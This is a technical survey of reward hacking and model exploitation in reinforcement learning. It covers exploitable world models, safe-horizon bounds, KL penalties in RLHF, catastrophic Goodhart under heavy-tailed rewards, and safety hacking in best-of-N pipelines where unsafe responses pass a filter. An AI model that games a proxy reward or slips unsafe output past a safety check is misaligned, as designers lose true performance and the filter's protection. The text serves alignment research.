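Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs and nothing after it breaks. Running it slowly never breaks it, while running it fast breaks it with probability 0.01 at each step. A learned model swaps the break probabilities of the two speeds. With a discount factor of 10/11, "always slow" has a true return of 11 and "always fast" has a true return of 10. The model predicts 10 for "always slow" and 11 for "always fast", so it is exploitable.

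### Why the linear proof fails

The level-set proof for rewards represents each policy as a single point, its visit counts, and both returns are linear functions of that point. When the transition models differ, each policy has two sets of visit counts. For example, "always fast" has a visit count of 10 for the running state in the true environment but 11 in the model. Each return is still linear in its own visit counts, but a hyperplane in one space generally corresponds to a curved surface in the other, so the step that compares two hyperplanes through the same point no longer works.

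Return is also non-linear in the transition probabilities. If running the machine fast breaks it with probability q per step, the return of "always fast" is 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). At γ = 10/11, the return is 11 for q = 0 and 1 for q = 1. For q = 0.5 it is about 1.8, whereas a linear function would give 6.

The coin-toss argument for policies with memory does carry over, because the return of the mixture rises linearly with λ under any transition model. (The agent has to remember the coin toss, or infer it from its past actions. The paper's definition of a non-stationary policy lets actions depend only on the state and the time step, which is too narrow for this argument.)

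For stationary policies, the gradient proof still works because it does not use linearity in the reward. It shows that if a policy set contains an open set, any two transition models that are nontrivial and not equivalent on the policy set form an exploitable pair.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the policy set matters. The environment has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and only state 0 gives a reward. The model is correct except that it adds a 30% chance of jumping to a random state at each step. On the one-parameter family of policies described earlier, where θ is the probability of the first action, the returns in the model and in the true environment both rise with θ, so the two are equivalent on this family.

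The same model is exploitable on the set of all stationary policies. From θ = 1/2, one can slightly raise the probability of the first action in state 1 and lower it in state 2, with the increase 1.3 times the decrease. A calculation from the paper's transition probabilities shows that this change raises the model return and lowers the true return. Because the agent starts in a random state, the random jumps affect the ranking of policies in the same way as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.63. The model therefore gives too little weight to later consequences.

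### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

Every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking in the true environment. Suppose π is truly better than π′, but the model ranks π′ higher. Let F be the visit counts in the true environment, and define a second reward function as

R′ = F(π′) − F(π).

Under R′, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by R′ · (F(π′) − F(π)), which is the sum of the squares of the entries of R′. This sum is positive because two policies with different true returns must have different visit counts. Since π has the higher true return, the two policies are a hacking pair.

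In the machine example, R′ is −11 for running slowly, 10 for running fast, and 1 for choosing "fast" after the machine has broken. Under R′, "always slow" has a return of −121 and "always fast" has 101. The difference is 222, which equals 11² + 10² + 1².

The construction proves less than it seems to, because it uses the model only to choose the pair of policies. R′ need not match the model's ranking of any other policies, and the negative of the true reward would also reverse the pair. The gradient proof better shows what the two problems have in common, since it treats both as conflicts between two returns.

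The converse is false. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for action a₁ in every state, another gives 1 for action a₂ in every state, and the policy set contains only "always a₁" and "always a₂". The two rewards are hackable, but under the first, the policies have returns of 1/(1 − γ) and 0 whatever the transition probabilities, so no wrong model can reverse their order. The paper presents this as an example for any MDP with at least two actions and γ above 0, but it works only for policies that ignore the state. The return of a policy that takes a₁ in some states and a₂ in others depends on how long the agent spends in each state, and therefore on the transition model.

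### Finite sets of policies

The corrected finite-set theorem guarantees a non-trivial unhackable proxy reward that is not equivalent to the true reward. There is no such guarantee for transition models. For example, if γ is 0, transitions don't affect the return, so all models are equivalent.

The paper gives a less obvious exception with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The agent starts in either state with probability 1/2, and γ is between 0 and 1. It earns 1 for taking a₀ in s₀ or a₁ in s₁, and 0 otherwise. The set contains three policies:

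| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Return under any transition model |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | a₁ | 1/(1 − γ) |
| a₀ | a₀ | strictly between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) |
| a₁ | a₀ | 0 |

The policy in the first row earns a reward at every step, and the one in the last row never does. The policy in the middle row earns a reward only in s₀, and it has some chance of starting in each state. The three policies therefore have the same order under every transition model, so no non-equivalent model exists, safe or unsafe.

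Every wrong model is harmless on this set, so this result is not bad news for a designer. The paper introduces the topic by saying that exploitation persists in finite policy sets, but nothing is exploitable in this example.

Part of the finite-set argument for rewards still works, although the paper does not use it. If no two policies in a finite set tie under the true model, and some other model ranks them differently, the true model can be blended gradually into the other one. Returns again change continuously, so a tie comes before any reversal. The model at the first tie is unexploitable and not equivalent to the true model, and it is non-trivial unless all the policies tie at once. With no ties under the true model, the guarantee can therefore fail only if no model changes the ranking, or if the first tie on every path to a different ranking includes all the policies. The paper leaves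 a full set of conditions as an open question and expresses doubt that a simple one exists.

### Small disagreements and the safe horizon

A designer may not mind if the model misranks two policies that are almost equally good. Skalse and colleagues suggested a relaxed definition for rewards that ignores pairs whose true returns differ by no more than some ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the threshold to both returns. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if the policy set contains policies π and π′ with

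J₁(π) − J₁(π′) > ε and J₂(π′) − J₂(π) > ε.

This version excludes some serious cases. When ε is 0.01 or above, for example, it excludes a change of policy that gains 0.01 in the model but loses 5 in reality.

In return, the relaxed definition allows a positive result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions, over all states and actions. (The total variation distance is the most by which two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event.) The safe horizon is

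H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, the two models are not ε-exploitable on any policy set.

The proof starts from a bound on how far apart the two returns of a single policy can be, which comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They track the overlap between the state distributions in the true environment and in the model. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. Only the rest can earn different rewards, and the difference is at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

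|J₁(π) − J₂(π)| ≤ B, where B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

Now suppose that π and π′ make the models ε-exploitable. Adding the two inequalities in the definition and regrouping gives

[J₁(π) − J₂(π)] + [J₂(π′) − J₁(π′)] > 2ε.

Each bracket is at most B, so such a pair can exist only if B exceeds ε. Setting B equal to ε gives a quadratic equation in h whose positive root is H.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1 − 1/11, or about 0.909. The machine example has these values. Its model ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and their returns differ by exactly 1 both in the model and in the true environment. At any longer horizon, both gaps would exceed 1. The paper uses this environment, without the story about a machine, to prove that the safe horizon can't be improved in general.

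The proof only limits the sum of the true loss and the model's predicted gain to 2ε, so the guarantee does not limit the true loss itself to ε. If the predicted gain is tiny, the proof does not rule out a true loss of nearly 2 in this case.

The bound can be very loose in a particular environment. A computer search in the paper found one exploitable model with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.81. On the one-parameter family of policies, this model's largest two-sided disagreement was 0.66, while the theorem's upper bound was 8.79.

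The guarantee also depends on the model's largest error on any single transition. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) repaired world models by comparing pairs of imagined runs for physical realism, concentrating on transitions where the model was uncertain. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. But δ is still 1 if the model gets even one transition completely wrong, such as by predicting a step through a wall. The safe horizon is then only 1 + ε, little more than one step when ε is small.

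Shortening the horizon can turn the training return into a proxy. The theorem uses the same discount factor for both returns, but a designer might care about returns at γ = 0.99 and train at γ = 0.909. *WoVR* (2026) instead reduces accumulated error by starting some imagined runs near important intermediate states, especially those where the current policy fails. The model then has fewer steps to predict before those states.

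### The same bound for rewards

The proof above also gives a graded result for reward hacking, which is derived here and is not a theorem in the paper. Suppose the transition model is correct and no entry of the proxy is off by more than c. The two returns of any policy then differ by at most c/(1 − γ), as an earlier section noted, and Lobel and Parr's bound gives the same value when the transition error is zero. The same regrouping limits the sum of the true loss and the proxy gain to 2c/(1 − γ), so when the proxy misranks two policies, the loss and the gain can't both exceed c/(1 − γ). For a tolerance of ε, the safe horizon is ε/c.

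| Size of the error (δ or c) | Safe horizon for transition errors, ε = 1 | Safe horizon for reward errors, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 10,000 |

The agent loses at most c each time it encounters an error in the reward. An error in the transitions can send it to a state where it loses all its later reward, as when the machine breaks. To make the horizon ten times longer, a designer must therefore make the reward ten times more accurate and the transition model about a hundred times more accurate.

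The value of c depends on how the designer writes the proxy, because adding a constant to the proxy changes c but not the ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) discusses this case. In the three-action example, the true reward (0, 1, 3) and the proxy (0, 1, 1) differ by up to 2. Adding 1 to every proxy entry gives (1, 2, 2), which differs from the true reward by exactly 1 everywhere, so the bound falls from 2 to 1. The actual largest two-sided disagreement is 0.5, which occurs when the agent moves from an even mixture of actions a and c to "always b".

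*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) standardises two rewards to remove differences in shaping and scale, then measures the distance between them. It proves that when a change of policy does not lower the proxy return, the true return falls by at most a fixed constant times this distance times the range of true returns.

A useful value of c is rarely available for a learned reward, because it has to hold for every state and action, including those that nobody has checked. Tests on a sample show only that the reward is accurate on similar data, but optimisation moves the policy towards different data. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, c = 1 is always valid, but the bound is then 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible difference in return.

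A uniform bound also counts errors that may have little effect on training, and one such error can make c large. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that, for softmax policies trained by policy gradient, a wrong reward for an output that is very unlikely under the initial policy makes almost no difference to the result.

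## Policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy

A learned reward is most accurate on outputs that resemble its training data. Language-model developers therefore often penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The best-known setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then raises the reward model's scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

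E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here U is the proxy reward of a response, π₀ is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

summed over all responses y. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For example, a response that the trained policy gives 1% of the time and the reference policy 0.001% of the time contributes 0.01 × log 1,000, or about 0.07 nats.

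According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the data on which the reward model was trained and discourages it from raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty also restricts what the policy can learn, and some recent large training runs omit it.

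This set contains every policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is within a fixed bound. In a finite environment with a fully random reference policy, it includes a small ball around the reference policy, so it contains hacking pairs unless the rewards are equivalent or one of them is trivial. A small bound therefore can't rule out hacking, but it might limit the damage.

### Heavy-tailed proxy rewards

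Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL budget sometimes puts no limit on the proxy return. The result depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with extreme scores. The proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy if the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(sx) · P(U > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

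Power laws meet this condition. A reward that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed.

If the proxy return is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy return above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. This theorem requires deterministic transitions and a return that depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions, because each new token extends the text and the reward model scores the finished response. The theorem holds regardless of how the proxy's errors relate to the true reward.

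To construct such a policy, choose a constant c and a large threshold t. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities, and scale down all other responses. The high-scoring responses now contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P₀(U > t)),

where P₀ is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. A policy produces the new distribution if it picks each token with its conditional probability given the text so far.

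Suppose that P₀(U > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 2. The reference policy produces scores above one million with probability 10⁻¹². Raising this probability to 0.001 adds at least 1,000 to the mean, because every such score exceeds one million. The actual gain is about 2,000, since these scores average two million. The cost is 0.001 × log 10⁹, less a small correction for the other responses, or about 0.02 nats. A higher threshold gives the same gain for less:

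| Threshold | Probability under the reference policy | New probability | Mean proxy return | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | about 2,002 | 0.02 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | about 2,002 | 0.00024 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | about 2,002 | 0.000003 |

If the true reward of every response lies between 0 and 1, the policy in the first row changes the mean true return by at most 0.001. More generally, Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy, any gain in true return shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. They call very high proxy return with no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

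The reference policy and the policy in the first row need not form a hacking pair, because the first-row policy's true return may equal or slightly exceed the reference policy's. But suppose another policy within the budget improves the true return by 0.01 and has a proxy return below 2,000. Switching from that policy to the one in the first row raises the proxy return and lowers the true return by at least 0.009.

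A larger β does not solve the problem. With β = 1,000, the policy in the first row has a penalty of about 20 and a gain of 2,000. For every β, policies in this family can make the penalised objective arbitrarily large, so it has no maximum.

### Light-tailed proxy rewards

With an exponential tail, P₀(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same change, raising the probability of scores above one million to 0.001, requires a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats. If the divergence is limited to 0.02 nats, no policy can raise the mean score from 1 to more than about 1.21.

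The difference comes from a standard inequality. For any λ > 0,

E[U] ≤ (KL + log E₀[e^(λU)]) / λ,

where E₀ is the average under the reference policy. If U is light-tailed, the average of e^(λU) is finite for some λ, so a finite KL budget gives a finite limit on the proxy return. If U is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every λ, and the inequality gives no limit.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives explicit limits from this inequality. If the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√(2KL). For exponential-type tails, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. In the example above, the limit comes to 0.22, close to the true maximum of 0.21.

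These limits apply to the proxy return, and the true return may or may not rise with it. Kwa and colleagues give conditions under which it does. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true return of the policy that maximises the penalised objective grows without limit as β goes to zero. The printed theorem omits the independence assumption, but it appears in the paper's discussion.

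Independence matters because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the policy therefore shifts probability towards high true reward exactly as it would if it were optimising V alone. For example, if V and X are both standard normal, half of any gain in proxy return is a gain in true return.

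The theorem also needs lighter tails than its statement requires. Suppose the true reward V is standard normal and the error X is exponential with mean 1. An optimal policy exists only when β is above 1. As β falls towards 1, the mean error grows without limit, while the mean true reward approaches 1. The limit as β goes to zero is defined only when the tails are lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are.

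Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the first model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found none that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, since heavy tails in V and X could cancel.

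Light tails have not prevented hacking in practice. Kwa and colleagues note that in experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), true performance fell once the policy had moved far enough from the reference policy, and they suspect that the errors depended on the true reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a language model against another model acting as judge, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight.

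Training can also find extreme scores that ordinary samples do not reveal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to find strings of tokens that a reward model overrates. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The score from that reward model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

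### Errors that depend on the true reward

A simpler way to study the effect of tails is to keep only the fraction α of outcomes with the highest proxy reward and examine how the true reward changes as α shrinks. The selected distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/α) from the original, so keeping the top 1% gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed this model with errors independent of the true reward. In one of their settings, the true reward V is uniform between 0 and 1. An outcome passes a threshold m on the proxy if its error exceeds m − V, so outcomes with V = 1 have an advantage over outcomes with V = 0 equal to

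P(X > m − 1) / P(X > m).

The tail of the error determines whether this advantage lasts.

| Tail of the error | Advantage as the threshold rises | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| normal | grows without limit | approaches 1 |
| exponential with rate λ | stays at e^λ | stays constant (0.58 if λ = 1) |
| power law | falls to 1 | rises, then falls back to 0.5 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtained the results for exponential and power-law errors, and the normal case follows from the same ratio. With power-law errors, extreme selection is no better than choosing at random. If the true reward also follows a power law and has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the top outcomes. If the error has the heavier tail, the proxy and the true reward become negatively correlated there.

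They also constructed a case in which the error depends on the true reward and the mean true reward falls to minus infinity. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the true reward, but its tail is heavier where the true reward is lower. Selecting for high proxy reward therefore favours the outcomes with the lowest true reward.

Without independence, the tails of V and X alone do not determine the result. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum version of the work by Kwa and colleagues, concluded that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence". That goes too far, because the result can be calculated once the form of the dependence is known. Majka and El-Mhamdi did this for two cases. They distinguish four outcomes, according to what happens as the proxy threshold rises:

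| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and true reward among selected outcomes | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| no Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| benign | approaches zero | approaches its maximum |
| weak | any | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| strong | any | approaches its minimum |

The categories overlap as written. Every strong case is also a weak case, and a correlation that stays positive while shrinking to zero satisfies the first two definitions.

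In their first case, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outcomes with proxy reward above m, the mean true reward is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for large m. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The true reward then rises without limit while its correlation with the proxy goes to zero, so the outcome is benign.

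If the error varies more than the true reward, the outcome can be strong even though every tail is light. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m. The true return still falls under a KL penalty. For these values, the optimal policy under the penalised objective raises the proxy return by 2/β and lowers the true return by 0.5/β, for every β. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the proxy return rises by about 0.28 and the true return falls by about 0.07. The reference policy and the optimal policy are therefore a hacking pair, and a smaller KL budget reduces the loss without eliminating it.

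In the other case, the true reward is exponential with mean 1, and the error follows a power law whose tail falls like x^−(b−1), so a larger b means a lighter tail. Outcomes with low true reward tend to have large errors. As the threshold m rises, the mean true reward among selected outcomes falls towards zero as (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, the mean true reward is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5.

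The apparent reversal of the usual result, that heavy tails are worse, comes from comparing the two errors at the same threshold. A threshold of 10 keeps about one outcome in 100 when b = 3 and one in 10,000 when b = 5. For large m, the mean true reward is about equal to the fraction of outcomes kept, for any b. At the same KL divergence, the two errors therefore lead to about the same mean true reward.

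### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It requires no training, but it defines a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is limited. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

or about 3.6 nats for N = 100. Earlier work had treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is only an upper bound, with an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N is.

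Best-of-N sampling avoids the worst effect of heavy tails because it makes each response at most N times as likely as under the reference policy. The policy in the first row of the earlier table made extreme responses a billion times as likely. With the same t⁻² tail, the mean proxy return is only about 18 for best-of-100 and grows roughly as the square root of N. Zhang and colleagues prove that it grows more slowly, as a power of log N, for a class of heavy tails lighter than power laws.

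The winning response can be bad even when its proxy return is modest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied a common pipeline that removes responses a safety model rejects, then returns the remaining response with the highest learned reward. The safety model wrongly accepts some unsafe responses, and they call it safety hacking when one of these wins.

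Suppose each draw has a 0.01 probability of being an unsafe response that passes the filter and outscores every possible safe response. The chance of at least one such response in N draws, and hence of safety hacking, is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. More generally, let p be the probability that a single draw is a safe response that passes the filter and scores above a threshold, and let q be the same probability for an unsafe response. If the threshold can rise with N so that Np goes to zero and Nq goes to infinity, the probability of safety hacking goes to one. This can happen even when the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small.

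This failure can occur without heavy-tailed reward errors. In a toy example by Wachi and colleagues, safe accepted responses make up 39% of draws and unsafe accepted responses make up 1%. The reward errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1 for unsafe ones. As N rises from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rises from 2.3% to 99.96% and the mean true reward falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. Yet the KL divergence from the distribution of accepted responses is at most about 8 nats.

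They also tested the pipeline on language models, with 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. With one reward model, safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The responses, the filter and the safety labels were identical, and so was the limit on KL divergence. Only the ranking of the accepted responses differed. (A separate classifier supplied the safety labels, so these rates depend on its accuracy.)

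Wachi and colleagues prove that limiting the chi-squared divergence, the subject of the next section, bounds the rate of safety hacking for any N. This limit can't remove the unsafe responses that the filter has already accepted.

### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so the theorem on catastrophic Goodhart no longer applies. If all proxy rewards lie in an interval of length B, the gain in proxy return is at most

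B√(KL/2).

For any fixed B, the gain must therefore vanish as the KL divergence goes to zero. Strictly, this applies to every language model with a limited response length, because such a model can produce only finitely many responses. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

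The size of B determines whether the bound is useful. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the bound is 0.1 if B is 1, but one million if B is ten million. In the t⁻² example, capping all scores at ten million only reduces the gain from about 2,000 to about 1,900 at the same divergence.

The same bound limits how far the true return can fall if the true reward is bounded. With true rewards between 0 and 1, no policy within 0.02 nats of the reference policy can lower the true return by more than 0.1. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules out any loss. Language-model training can easily exceed 2 nats, because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

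Zhang and colleagues tested large finite rewards by raising the absolute value of a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of individual responses but makes extreme scores much larger. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. With a penalty that punishes large increases in probability more severely, they levelled off instead. The experiment held β at 1, so enlarging the extreme scores also weakened the penalty relative to the reward. The shape of the reward's tail may therefore not explain the whole collapse.

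A policy can over-optimise a proxy reward even when that reward is bounded. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Under best-of-N sampling, the true reward falls as N increases past a threshold.

Capping a reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are naturally heavy-tailed. If its reward has a lower limit, the agent has no incentive to avoid losses far below that limit.

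## Proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy

A limit on KL divergence can bound the rise in proxy return, but it does not show whether the true return rises or falls. That requires assuming some connection between the two rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that they are correlated on the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and uses this assumption to define reward hacking and derive a lower bound on the change in true return.

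### The definition

Laidlaw and colleagues criticize earlier definitions of reward hacking for two reasons. First, the 2022 definition doesn't exclude unreasonable proxies. Training a system on −R, the negative of the true reward, would lower the true return, but they argue that this is not reward hacking, because −R was never a reasonable proxy. Second, they want a threshold for the true return. A language model that produces nonsense after training on a learned reward has clearly hacked it, but deciding whether a model that gives mediocre answers has done so requires a threshold.

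A reference policy addresses both complaints. Designers usually have some typical behaviour in mind when they choose a reward. In one of the paper's examples, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which is a sensible choice because higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving.

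Let π₀ be the reference policy and μ₀ its occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues multiply returns by 1 − γ, so J(π) is the average reward over the state-action pairs that π visits. As before, J₁ is the true return and J₂ the proxy return. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the true reward R₁ and the proxy reward R₂ under μ₀. The correlation is

r = E₀[(R₁ − J₁(π₀)) · (R₂ − J₂(π₀))] / (σ₁σ₂),

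where E₀ is the average under μ₀. A reward counts as a correlated proxy if r is positive. A policy π optimised for such a proxy is reward hacking if J₁(π) < J₁(π₀), and the proxy is hackable if this holds for some policy that maximises J₂.

The proxy and true rewards can differ by any amount in states the reference policy never visits. In the traffic simulator, training on average speed produces a car that stops permanently on the on-ramp. Average speed rises because highway traffic no longer has to let anyone merge, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive. Human drivers almost never stop like this, so the behavior hardly affects the correlation between the two rewards.

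Learned rewards often satisfy the definition. If the mean squared error of a learned reward under the reference policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε, and the same argument gives the stronger bound √(1 − ε). This condition is much easier to check than a uniform bound on the error.

### Comparison with the 2022 definition

In the three-action example, let the true reward be (0, 1, 3) and let the reference policy choose a, b and c with equal probability. Its true return is then 4/3, which becomes the threshold. The table compares the verdicts for several proxies.

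| Proxy reward for a, b, c | Correlation r | True return of proxy-optimal policies | Hackable relative to the uniform policy? | Hackable on all stationary policies (2022)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2.9 | 0.9999 | 3 | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 1.01 | 0.76 | 3 | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.76 | 1 to 3 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0, −1, −3 | −1 | 0 | not a correlated proxy | yes |

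Unlike the 2022 definition, the new definition separates the nearly perfect proxy in the top row from the bad ones on this set. It also removes the symmetry between the two rewards, since only the true return has a threshold. It excludes the normally distributed example in the previous section, where the true return decreased for every KL penalty, because the correlation there is about −0.35.

In the second row, "always b" has a proxy return only 0.01 below the best, but its true return of 1 is below the threshold. Training that stops slightly early could end at "always b", yet the proxy does not count as hackable because its only optimal policy is "always c".

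Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on how good the reference policy is. If the reference policy takes a with probability 0.6 and b and c with probability 0.2 each, its true return is 0.8. Every policy that maximises the proxy (0, 1, 1) has a higher true return than that, so the proxy is no longer hackable. A large fall in true return need not count as hacking. Moving from a policy that takes c with probability 0.9 and a otherwise to one that takes b with probability 0.8 and c with probability 0.2 lowers the true return from 2.7 to 1.4, which is still above the original threshold of 4/3.

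The new definition is sometimes stricter than the 2022 definition. Suppose a language model receives easy and hard prompts equally often. The true reward is 1 for an easy prompt plus 1 for a good answer, and the proxy is 1 for an easy prompt and 0 for a hard one. If the reference policy gives good answers half the time, the correlation is 0.71. The model does not choose its prompts, so every policy has the same proxy return, which makes the proxy trivial and hence unhackable under the 2022 definition. The proxy is hackable under the new definition because a policy that always answers badly still maximises it, while earning a true return of 0.5 against the reference policy's 1. All of the correlation comes from the prompts, which the policy does not control, and this possibility also matters for the theorems below.

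### A lower bound on the true improvement

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues applies to any policy π that never takes an action in a state where the reference policy never takes it. For such a policy,

[J₁(π) − J₁(π₀)] / σ₁ ≥ (1/r) · { [J₂(π) − J₂(π₀)] / σ₂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures μ of π and μ₀ of the reference policy,

χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a).

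The left side is the true improvement in units of the true reward's standard deviation. The right side rises with the proxy improvement and falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. A designer who knows r can compute the right side without knowing the true reward.

To prove the theorem, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them Z₁ and Z₂. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is Z₂ − rZ₁. Under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Its mean under π is therefore

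Σ (Z₂ − rZ₁) · (μ − μ₀).

If we multiply the first factor by √μ₀ and divide the second by √μ₀, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum by √((1 − r²) · χ²). So the rescaled proxy gain minus r times the rescaled true gain is at most this amount, and rearranging gives the theorem.

For the proxy (0, 1, 1) and the uniform reference policy, σ₁ is about 1.247, σ₂ about 0.471 and r about 0.756.

| Policy | Proxy gain in units of σ₂ | χ² | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain in units of σ₁ |
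|---|---|---|---|---|
| even mixture of b and c | 0.71 | 0.5 | +0.32 | +0.53 |
| always b | 0.71 | 2 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| always c | 0.71 | 2 | −0.29 | +1.34 |

All three policies maximise the proxy return, but the bound guarantees improvement only for the even mixture. The bound for "always b" is nearly exact. "Always c" is the best policy but has the same bound, because nothing in the proxy or the reference policy distinguishes b from c.

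Maximising the right side amounts to maximising

J₂(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ₂√(1 − r²).

The bound is zero at the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the bound scores at least zero on it and can't be reward hacking. Because of the square root, the penalty shrinks at the same rate as the proxy gain near the reference policy. The gain there is proportional to the size of the change in policy, while χ² and the KL divergence are proportional to its square. A penalty proportional to either divergence is therefore too weak to stop a small enough step that raises the proxy, whatever the step does to the true return.

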